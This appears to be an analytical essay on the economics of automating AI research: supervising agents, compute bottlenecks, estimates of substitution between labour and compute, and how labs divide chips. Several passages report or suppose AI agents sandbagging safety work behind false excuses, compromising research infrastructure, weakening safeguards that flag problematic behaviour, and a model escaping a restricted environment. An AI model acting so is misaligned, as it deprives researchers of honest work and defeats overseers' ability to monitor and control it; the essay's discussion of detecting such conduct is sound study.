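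Anthropic replies that leaps like this are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also suspects that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. The first point is a good reason to expect agents to do a lot of valuable research without coming up with original goals. But fixing what breaks involves many small decisions about what to try next, and in Anthropic's own test, models usually didn't improve on a researcher who was already choosing well.

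### Poor work that is hard to notice

Supervision becomes much harder if an agent can do a task but does it badly without saying so. For example, an agent might finish 30% of coding tasks that a lab describes as work on more capable models, but only 20% of equally hard tasks that the lab describes as safety research.

Training might cause such a gap if it left the agent with objections to some of the work, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. An open refusal would be much easier to supervise than a false excuse, because the researcher would lose only a few minutes and could rewrite the request or do the work herself. If the agent instead reported an obstacle that didn't exist, she might spend an hour looking for a way around it or give up on a good idea.

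She probably would not notice the pattern from her own tasks, because this agent usually fails under both descriptions. If the tasks were independent, a lab would need to grade nearly 300 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 20% and 30% at the 5% significance level.

Tests of whether an agent keeps to its permissions are useful, but an agent could pass them and still do poor work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it called the model "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", citing tests in which Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

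Some agents at OpenAI have crossed security boundaries. On July 20, 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A researcher who checks only whether her agent's code works could miss such a change, so the lab also has to monitor what its agents do while they work.

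To catch an agent that quietly underperforms, a lab can give it the same task under different descriptions, or give the task to a different model, and compare the results. Running everything twice would roughly double token use, so a lab would probably have to limit this check to a sample of its safety research.

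## Whether more research labour helps when experiments are limited

Even an agent that needed no supervision would have to test its ideas, and testing a new training method means training models with it. New chips can take months to arrive, so a lab's research labour can grow many times while its experiment compute stays about the same. How much the lab gains depends on how well the extra labour can make up for the experiments the lab can't run.

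### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for writing code and analysing results and two for training models. If agents do the eight days of work ten times as fast, it takes 0.8 days, but training still takes two. The whole project takes 2.8 days, which is only about 3.6 times as fast.

This is Amdahl's law again, with training runs as the part that doesn't speed up. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

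1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at 80%, agents that worked 100 times as fast would make the project 4.8 times as fast. Even instant work couldn't make it more than 5 times as fast, because the training would still take two days.

As agents get faster, the lab should also change what it buys. Once the project takes 2.8 days, doubling the agents' speed again saves 0.4 days, but doubling the speed of training saves 1 day. A lab that was right to spend on agents in January could be better off buying chips for experiments by December.

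Amdahl's law assumes the project needs two days of training, however carefully it is planned. In practice, a few more days of analysis might show that half the runs were unnecessary. Economists allow for this with a formula in which a lab can partly replace one input with another.

### How easily labour can replace compute

The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = (*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

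Here *Y* is research output, *L* is research labour from people and agents, and *K* is experiment compute. All three start at 1, so *L* = 10 means ten times today's labour. The weight of labour relative to compute is *a*. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute, and ρ (rho) determines it through σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If σ is 0, every idea needs a fixed number of chip-hours, and extra labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows how output changes when labour grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights (*a* = 0.5).

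| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1 ÷ (*a*/*L* + (1 − *a*)/*K*), which is Amdahl's law in another form. With *a* = 0.8 and ten times the labour, it gives 3.6, the same as for the ten-day project.

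When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however much labour is added, but the ceiling can be very high. With ten times the labour, a lab with σ = 0.9 would produce almost as much as one with σ = 1, and it would need enormously more labour before its ceiling of 512 times its starting output mattered. A σ of 0.5 is a much more serious limit, because ten times the labour already brings the lab close to its ceiling of twice its starting output.

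### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one lab in one year, and they assumed that people did all the research in that period.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, comes from how the labs responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that can easily replace labour will buy a lot more compute per employee. If the relative price of labour doubles, a lab that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per employee if σ is 2, but only 41% more if σ is 0.5. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages and the labs bought far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate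 of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then defined the compute input differently. Labs want to know whether a method works in their largest models, so informative experiments may have to grow as those models do. The researchers therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning experiments close to the size of the lab's largest training runs. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held fixed, ten times the labour would raise output 4.6-fold if σ were 2.58 and wouldn't raise it at all if σ were zero.

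The estimates differ so much because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of an arithmetic operation falls to a tenth, but the largest models need 100 times as many operations, so an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, a lab moves most of its budget from wages to compute. If research depends on the number of operations, the lab has spent a larger share of its budget on something that got cheaper, as firms do when one input can easily replace another. If it depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, that larger share went to something that got more expensive, which suggests that the lab couldn't do without them.

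Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. The data for the simpler one are better, but accounting for the size of the largest AI models completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler model were right.

Neither estimate uses direct records of research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data make it hard to estimate how labs respond to having more. The headcounts are also flawed because they include people in operations and product teams.

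The researchers repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

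Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate for research compute to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The standard error is about 0.1, so 0.89 is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the gap between them makes little practical difference for a tenfold increase in labour.

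Applying either number to a lab full of agents is also risky. From 2014 to 2024, compute grew faster than staff, so the data come from labs where compute per researcher was rising. Agents would lower that ratio by adding far more labour for each chip. The formula uses the same σ in both directions, but a real lab might find it easy to save some compute at first and nearly impossible to save more later.

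### When the value of σ decides whether progress runs away

Economists care whether σ is above or below 1 because of the possibility of a software-only intelligence explosion, an extreme form of recursive self-improvement. In this scenario, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms, so progress keeps accelerating without new chips.

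In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether an explosion can happen depends on σ, φ (phi) and λ, the "stepping on toes" exponent. φ is above 1 if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find and below 1 if it makes the next one harder. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ itself to be greater than 1, which they find implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then also set off an explosion.

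If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments, is below 1, adding labour would still allow a large but temporary acceleration. With σ at 0.9 and equal weights on labour and experiments, research output could in theory rise several hundredfold before the shortage of experiments stopped further growth.

Papers from autumn 2026 leave the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates that, in three areas of AI research, growth in research labour is enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But it concludes from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment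 compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model, so its results cover only how well AI can replace human thinking.

More chips for experiments might not remove every limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible bottlenecks: data, compute for running agents, compute for training the final models and human labour for the parts of research that agents can't do.

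### The case that compute is the bottleneck

AI researchers have practical reasons for expecting a shortage of experiments. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the employee and thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour and enough chips to run the copies, while its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

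The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most of them saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so extra labour would not speed up progress enormously. Another could name many things worth improving, including model design and the choice of training data, but said the copies would still need compute to test each one.

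In the production function with equal weights, a twofold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to a σ of 0.5, and a 20-fold gain to a σ of about 0.93. These conversions are rough because the researchers were estimating the pace of AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from larger training runs that extra labour wouldn't enlarge. The formula also doesn't account for copies repeating some of one another's work.

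The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks, so they are a small and biased sample. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade, so it is striking that even their most optimistic estimate was a factor of 20 from a 900-fold increase in labour. But they gave these answers well before labs began to rely on agents, so they had to guess what abundant AI labour would be like.

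Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a test of newer agents that gives each one 12 hours and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for training compute and data. Across 21 tasks in areas such as language-model training and computer use, stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more money, which suggests that spending on compute and data limited their results at the lower budgets. The results don't show whether more agents could have made up for a smaller budget. Testing that would require varying the number of agents while keeping the budget fixed.

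### Getting more out of the same chips

People who doubt that compute is such a tight limit think that a lab with abundant labour could learn much more from each experiment, for example by choosing experiments better. Suppose a lab can test 100 ideas a month and one in ten works, so it finds ten that work. If agents could study the ideas beforehand and throw out half of the bad ones without losing any good ones, about 18% of the remaining ideas would work, and the lab would find about 18 a month with the same chips.

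The researchers in Forethought's interviews disagreed about how much a lab could gain in this way. One thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that AI researchers might pick more of the valuable ones. Another replied that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become at it. That researcher also thought past experiments give little guidance about what to try next.

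Agents could also watch experiments constantly and stop the bad ones early. If 82% of the lab's remaining experiments fail, and agents can recognise and stop half of these a quarter of the way through, the average experiment takes 31% less compute. The lab can then run 44% more experiments on the same compute budget. But agents would have to avoid stopping methods that start slowly and overtake the others later.

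Avoiding bugs would also save compute. If bugs ruin one run in five, eliminating them gives the lab 25% more useful runs. One interviewee thought the gain would be large if bugs include experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question. Ordinary coding errors waste less compute in the largest experiments, because researchers usually find them in smaller trials first. They are more common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its attempts.

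Together, better choices, early stopping and fewer bugs would give the lab in this example about 3.3 times as many successful ideas from the same chips. The lab couldn't repeat this gain indefinitely, because once every run is free of bugs, more labour can't remove any more. If the compute needed for near-frontier experiments tripled every year and the lab got no new chips, that would cancel the whole gain in about a year.

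### Replacing large experiments with small ones

Running smaller experiments could save more compute. If a lab can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size of its largest one, it can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one. Most of the cost of a small experiment is the labour of writing the code, which agents can reduce a great deal.

For example, a contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, developed Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. Muon reduced the contest's training time by 21% in October 2024. Developers have since used it in far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*).

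Small tests can also miss methods that work only on larger models. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works well with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab that had tested it only on the smaller models might have abandoned it. Researchers can reduce this risk by looking for the smallest scale at which an experiment is still informative, but they may not know that scale in advance.

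In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't change σ. It lets the lab start with a thousand times as many experiments, but each one still needs more compute as the largest models grow. The compute limit would ease only if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from ever smaller ones. The argument about compute depends a lot on whether they can, which neither the estimates of σ nor the interviews settle.

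Some research needs little compute. The interviewees gave the examples of better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning, a short additional round of training for a particular purpose. One of them thought the company would use its AI workers to earn money and buy more chips. If so, experiment compute wouldn't stay fixed for long, although ordering and installing the chips would take time.

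### When agents run out of easy improvements

Extra agents can also add little in a lab with plenty of chips, because some improvements may be beyond them. Cunningham and Shetty of METR compare research to picking apples with a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches. Once the robot has quickly picked all the low apples, perhaps including some that people have missed, a second robot of the same height doesn't help much.

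In their model, agents can reach a share *q* of all possible improvements, while people can find any of them. If a lab spends *x*_A on agents and *x*_H on people, the share of improvements still undiscovered is

*q* · e^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − *q*) · e^(−*r*_H*x*_H)

The rates *r*_A and *r*_H are how quickly agents and people find improvements per dollar. Spending on agents appears only in the part of the formula for improvements that agents can find, so it doesn't help find the others.

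Suppose agents can find 40% of the possible improvements to a program, and find those five times as fast as people do for the same money (*r*_A = 0.5 and *r*_H = 0.1 per $1,000). The table shows the share of all improvements that the lab finds.

| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25% | 18% | 25% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% | 41% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% | 66% |
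| $20,000 | 40% | 86% | 88% |

Agents achieve more than people for the same money until spending reaches about $4,400, which METR calls the expenditure horizon. The best plan is to start with agents and switch to people after about $2,000, when an extra dollar spent on either brings the same improvement. By then the agents have found a quarter of all improvements, which would have cost about $2,900 with people. This saves the lab about $900, however long the project continues.

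Better agents would help much more than additional ones. If a new model could reach 60% of the improvements, the lab would use it for about $3,600 of work and save about $3,300. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation of agents to bring a jump in progress, after which people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. In many other economic models, AI makes people permanently more productive or replaces them completely, so the acceleration lasts.

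Cunningham and Shetty don't expect to see such neat jumps in practice. AI companies release new models frequently, agents help people with their own research, and a discovery by a person can open up a new set of easy improvements for agents.

The model also affects how to interpret claims that an agent can do a certain amount of human work. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could do about a week of professional work on an optimisation problem. In another, they put it at about a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. Either way, running the agent twice doesn't produce twice as much, because the first run has already found most of what the agent can find. An agent will look much weaker on a program that other agents have already improved than on one that only people have worked on.

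Some of the evidence comes from attempts to make programs faster or training more efficient. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model on a single chip. The agent tried about 700 changes in about two days and found around 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an older model, by about 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Most were small adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT contest, two contributions by AI systems improved training time by only about 1% each, compared with 21% for the Muon optimizer.

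Karpathy's experiment also illustrates the compute limit. Each training run took about five minutes, so 700 runs would take 58 hours, and the chip must have been busy almost all the time. A second agent would have had to wait for it. But only about 3% of the changes helped, so rejecting bad ideas more reliably in advance could have saved most of the chip time.

Agents can now solve harder problems than they could then. OpenAI's agents, for example, have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But a mathematical proof needs no training runs, so this result is better evidence of how hard a problem agents can solve than of what they can do with a fixed number of experiments. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that training a large model on its main body of data may be the hardest area for agents, because it takes a lot of time and money to learn whether a change works at full scale.

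The model leaves out experiment compute, so a lab could be short of good ideas and chips at the same time. Hiring more researchers would help if the lab's agents have run out of good ideas while chips are available. If the chips are fully booked, new researchers would have to wait for them along with the agents.

### What researchers would trade for their agents

The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that having agents for three months would be worth losing 40% of the team. If agents only add labour, that is equivalent to everyone who stays doing 67% more work.

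But 67% more labour would produce less than 67% more research. With equal weights for labour and compute, a team that kept all its people and its agents would produce 25% more if σ were 0.5, 29% more if σ were 1 and 31% more if σ were 2. If σ were zero, it would produce nothing extra, because it would have a fixed number of experiments to run. Agents could still replace labour, so the respondents could truthfully say that agents were worth 40% of their colleagues.

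The survey's other trade, giving up 30% of the team's compute for agents according to EconoTimes, is some evidence against that extreme case. If labour couldn't replace any compute and the team's chips were all in use, this trade would make no sense. With equal weights, a team with 67% more labour could lose 29% of its compute and still match its earlier output if σ were 0.5, 40% if σ were 1 and 50% if σ were 2. The survey's 30% closely fits a σ of about 0.5.

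This isn't a reliable estimate of σ, because the weights are unknown. A σ of 1 fits both answers equally well if labour has a weight of 0.41 and compute 0.59. Respondents may also have understood "their team's compute" in different ways. Some of it might be idle, and some might be running the agents.

The answers also depend on how respondents imagined the trade. A researcher who imagined going back to last year's agents would presumably give up fewer colleagues than one who imagined writing all her code by hand. A respondent who assumed she could choose who left might keep the six most productive people in a team of ten. A team that lost 40% of its people for three months could still ask other teams for help, but this would be harder if every team at OpenAI made the same trade.

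A short trial also favours agents because the team would notice at once if its code took longer to fix, but it might take a year to notice the loss of a colleague who would have had an important idea.

People can also confuse working faster with producing more value. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from how much time they saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display hardly matters to her project. If she judges by the time she saved, she may overestimate how many colleagues her agents could replace.

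The survey is therefore evidence that OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly, but it can't show that the company could do the same research with 40% fewer people. A lab could test this more directly by randomly giving some teams more agents and others more experiment compute, then asking reviewers to judge the results without knowing which teams got what. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ. Such a trial would have to last until the teams finished their experiments, and a lab might be reluctant to leave its best researchers short of chips for that long.

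## How a lab divides its chips between agents, experiments and customers

A chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment or serve a customer at the same time. For a lab that already has its chips, the main cost of an agent is therefore its opportunity cost, which is what the chips it uses would otherwise have produced.

The opportunity cost of running an agent changes from hour to hour. When few customers are online and no experiments are waiting, an agent may cost little more than its electricity. At a busy hour, when customers would pay $71 for the same tokens, the agent costs the lab $71 in revenue, even if running it costs half as much. If the chips would otherwise have run an experiment, the lab gets that result later or not at all. API prices measure the opportunity cost well only when the lab would otherwise have sold the tokens.

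### When agents are worth their chips

The simplest case has no customers. A lab has *H* researchers and one cluster, which could do the work of *M* researchers if the lab used it only for agents. The lab gives agents a share *s* of the chips and keeps the rest for experiments. Its research output is

output = (*H* + *sM*)^α × (1 − *s*)^(1−α)

The first bracket is research labour and the second is experiment compute. Output rises by α (alpha) percent when labour rises by 1%, and by 1 − α percent when experiment compute rises by 1%. This is the production function from the previous section with σ equal to 1. The examples below use α = 0.4, close to the 0.41 that fits both answers in OpenAI's staff survey.

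Moving a few more chips to agents raises output as long as the extra labour adds more than the lost experiments take away:

α*M* ÷ (*H* + *sM*) > (1 − α) ÷ (1 − *s*)

The best share is the one at which the two sides are equal:

*s* = α − (1 − α)*H*/*M*

If this is negative, the lab should run no agents. With 1,000 researchers, the best share is 20% when *M* is 3,000 and 38% when *M* is 30,000.

If a lab has 1,000 researchers and its cluster could do the work of another 1,000, moving the first 1% of its chips to agents adds the work of ten researchers. This 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.4%, but losing 1% of its experiment compute lowers output by 0.6%. If the cluster could do the work of 3,000, the same chips would add 3% to labour and raise output by 1.2%, twice the loss. The two effects cancel at the threshold, where *M* is 1,500, or *H*(1 − α)/α in general.

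Below the threshold, agents can do useful work, but the lab would gain more by using their chips for something else. This is true even though agents cost little compared with a researcher's salary, because the lab is choosing between two uses of chips it already has.

Large labs probably passed the threshold some time ago. The survey answers implied that an agent-workday is worth about 12% of a human workday. An agent running around the clock completes three agent-workdays a day, so it does about 36% of a researcher's work. Matching 1,500 researchers would therefore take about 4,200 agents. At Epoch AI's estimate of four agents per chip with long contexts, that is roughly 1,000 modern chips, or one per researcher. Both inputs are very rough, but a lab with hundreds of thousands of chips would have enough even if the true number were many times higher.

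### Less experiment compute for each agent

The next table assumes that the 1,000 researchers share 30,000 chips. *M* rises from row to row because agents become better or need less compute, while the number of chips stays the same. "Workers" means researchers plus agents, counted in researcher-equivalents.

| Researchers the cluster could match (*M*) | Best share for agents | Workers | Experiment chips per worker | Output compared with no agents |
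|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0% | 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 20% | 1,600 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 30,000 | 38% | 12,400 | 1.5 | 2.05 |
| 300,000 | 39.8% | 120,400 | 0.15 | 5.0 |

Just above the threshold, agents add little to the lab's research. At *M* = 3,000, the lab gives up a fifth of its experiment compute and gets 6% more research. Agents have to become much better to double its output.

Experiment compute per worker falls quickly because the number of workers multiplies while the number of experiment chips doesn't. Between the second row and the last, the lab's experiment chips drop only from 24,000 to about 18,000, but 75 times as many workers share them. At the best division, each worker always has (1 − α)/α times as much experiment compute as it takes to run one researcher-equivalent of agents, which is 1.5 times when α is 0.4. If running a researcher-equivalent takes a tenth as many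 chips, each worker therefore gets a tenth as many chips for experiments.

If the lab in the second row instead bought ten times as many chips, *M* would also rise to 30,000, but each worker would still have 15 chips for experiments.

With 1.5 chips per worker, agents could run thousands of small experiments like Karpathy's, each on a single chip. No agent could test a method on a very large model unless the lab took chips away from many others. A lab with many agents must therefore choose between thousands of small experiments and a few large ones, and it may do best if most of its agents design and analyse experiments instead of starting their own.

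The formula probably gives agents too many chips, because it assumes they never duplicate one another's work. If the "stepping on toes" exponent λ, which accounts for duplication, is 0.5 for the whole workforce, the best share for agents falls from 38% to 22.5% at *M* = 30,000, and from 20% to zero at *M* = 3,000.

A σ below 1 makes a larger difference. With σ at 0.5, the best share for agents is about 10% at *M* = 30,000 and 4% at *M* = 300,000. A few chips then supply as much labour as the lab's experiments can use, so when agents improve further, the lab should move some chips from agents to experiments.

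OpenAI's actual share looks much lower than 38%. Its October figures imply that agents used at least $3,260 a day per researcher at API prices. At that rate, agents for 2,000 researchers would use about $2.4 billion a year. That would be $1.2 billion of compute at cost if Epoch AI's guess of a 50% margin is right. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half of that goes to research, agents would take about 5% of research compute.

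The 2,000 researchers and the even split are assumptions, and the heaviest users may spend far more than the minimum. Still, a fairly low share would make sense if supervision and experiments limit how much agent work the lab can use. The share could also soon be out of date, since use has been growing fast.

### What labs spend on research, staff and customers

Labs don't publish how they divide chips between agents and experiments, but Epoch AI has published a broader breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese labs had to release detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections near the end of 2025.

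| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (including other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

Research compute was the largest expense at all three labs. It cost about three times as much as staff at MiniMax and about two and a half times as much at Z.ai. Even at Anthropic, it cost more than staff and all other non-compute expenses combined. These labs were already spending more on research compute than on staff before agents did much of the work.

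Only a small part of research compute goes to the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at around $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

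A lab can't easily interrupt a final training run to free some chips briefly for agents. But if final runs take only a tenth of research compute, most of the rest could go to agents. None of these breakdowns lists agents separately, so a lab could move a lot of compute from experiments to agents without any visible change in its accounts.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development and nearly $6 billion to sales, marketing and other costs, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Much of the remaining $9 billion or so presumably went to serving customers. The $19 billion covers researchers' pay as well as chips.

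The newest figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up 53% of those costs. A year earlier, Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure, about 72% of its operating costs, and had revenue of $1.2 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion.

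Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled in that year, while its other operating costs rose almost ninefold, from about $0.9 billion to $8.0 billion. Compute therefore became a smaller share of its costs, when a larger share would be expected if the company were buying chips instead of paying people. This is weak evidence about research staff because the other costs also include sales and administration, and stock-based pay may have risen with the company's value.

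### What customers would have paid

Anthropic's chips have become much more valuable in commercial use. Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter on Anthropic's filing, reports that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore rose from about 40 cents to about $2.08.

These ratios include compute for research, which brings in no immediate revenue, so a dollar spent on serving customers must have brought in more than $2.08 on average. If Anthropic had turned away customers to run more agents, it could have lost over two dollars in sales for each dollar of compute it moved. It would have lost less if those customers were less profitable than average, and nothing if it could have run the agents on idle chips.

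The trend reversed in the third quarter. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in those three months, more than in the whole first half. Revenue was $16.8 billion, so this spending came to just under 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic may have used the extra chips for research or bought them for customers it didn't have yet.

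A lab that cared only about this quarter's profit would run agents and experiments only on chips whose time it couldn't sell to customers. Anthropic has a reason to act differently, because it expects research to decide whether it keeps its customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

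Research and sales compete for the same chips in the short term, but over a few years they depend on each other. If Anthropic is right, using too many chips to serve customers today would leave it with a worse model to sell next year. But it also needs revenue to pay for the roughly $800 billion of compute it has committed to buy.

A company can also rent its chips to others. SpaceX now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it in AI. When a company can do this, an hour of a chip's time is worth at least what another lab would pay for it, so even a company with no customers of its own gives up rental income when it runs an agent on its chips.

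### OpenAI's chips in July and August 2026

Chips are valuable partly because a lab can move them quickly between many uses. OpenAI's September report contains an unusually clear example, which arose because the company had to restrict its own research.

OpenAI shut down a training service on July 20 after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. The service ran containers, which are sealed-off software environments where models could practise tasks. OpenAI restored it with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Until August 6, most of the chips still running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models were testing the new safety and security measures.

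On August 7, OpenAI added another restriction, requiring researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. It had preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level of hacking ability that calls for stronger protection under the company's safety rules. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

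These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, or 100 chips for about every 290 on other models. Astra-class work then lost 59 of those 100 chips and other work gained 50, so the total fell from about 390 to 381, or about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", but the two restrictions had very different effects. The July shutdown affected a service that many projects needed, so researchers could not keep the chips busy just by switching to another model. The August rules covered one class of models, and the rest of the research system still worked. How easily a lab can move its chips seems to depend on whether its other projects have the software, security and ideas to use them.

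The 85% figure also counts chips rather than the value of the work they did. Researchers had presumably put those chips on Astra because they expected to learn more there. If each reassigned chip produced half as much value as before, OpenAI recovered only about 43% of the lost value. The comparison covers only reinforcement learning in a single week, and some of the increase on other models might have happened anyway.

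The example is somewhat discouraging for anyone trying to slow a particular kind of AI development, because a rule that limits work on one dangerous model may leave a lab's total research almost unchanged and could even speed up its next model. But caution also costs a lab less if it can restrict a risky model without leaving its most expensive equipment idle. OpenAI had to be cautious again within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company paused training after a research model escaped from a restricted environment on September 20.

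### Who decides

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 podcast interview that senior leaders set the split between research and products, while the chief scientist and the head of research divide the research share among projects. He described the allocation process as "pain and suffering". A small team handles the daily changes and looks for older projects that are winding down when a new one needs chips.

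OpenAI's leaders have also freed chips by dropping whole projects. 财联社 reports that Altman asked all staff in 2025 to focus on improving the company's chatbot. Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved several expensive side projects, including its video generator, Sora.

At Anthropic, a few people will keep control of such choices even after it sells shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The filing's opening pages don't describe how managers divide chips among research teams.

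A promise from a lab's leaders doesn't guarantee that a team gets its chips. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The promise's wording was itself a weakness because it referred to a fixed amount of compute. If total compute triples each year, the rate You gives for OpenAI's compute spending, an amount that starts as 20% of the total falls to about 2% after two years. A team that wants to keep its share would do better to ask for a percentage of future compute. Safety teams have particular reason to worry about this, since their work may bring in little revenue and other teams can always point to experiments that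 would improve the next product.

### Why a few researchers may get most of the chips

A team that divides its chips equally among its members may be unable to run large experiments. If a thousand researchers have 30 chips each, none of them can test an idea that needs 5,000, so somebody has to choose whose idea gets them.

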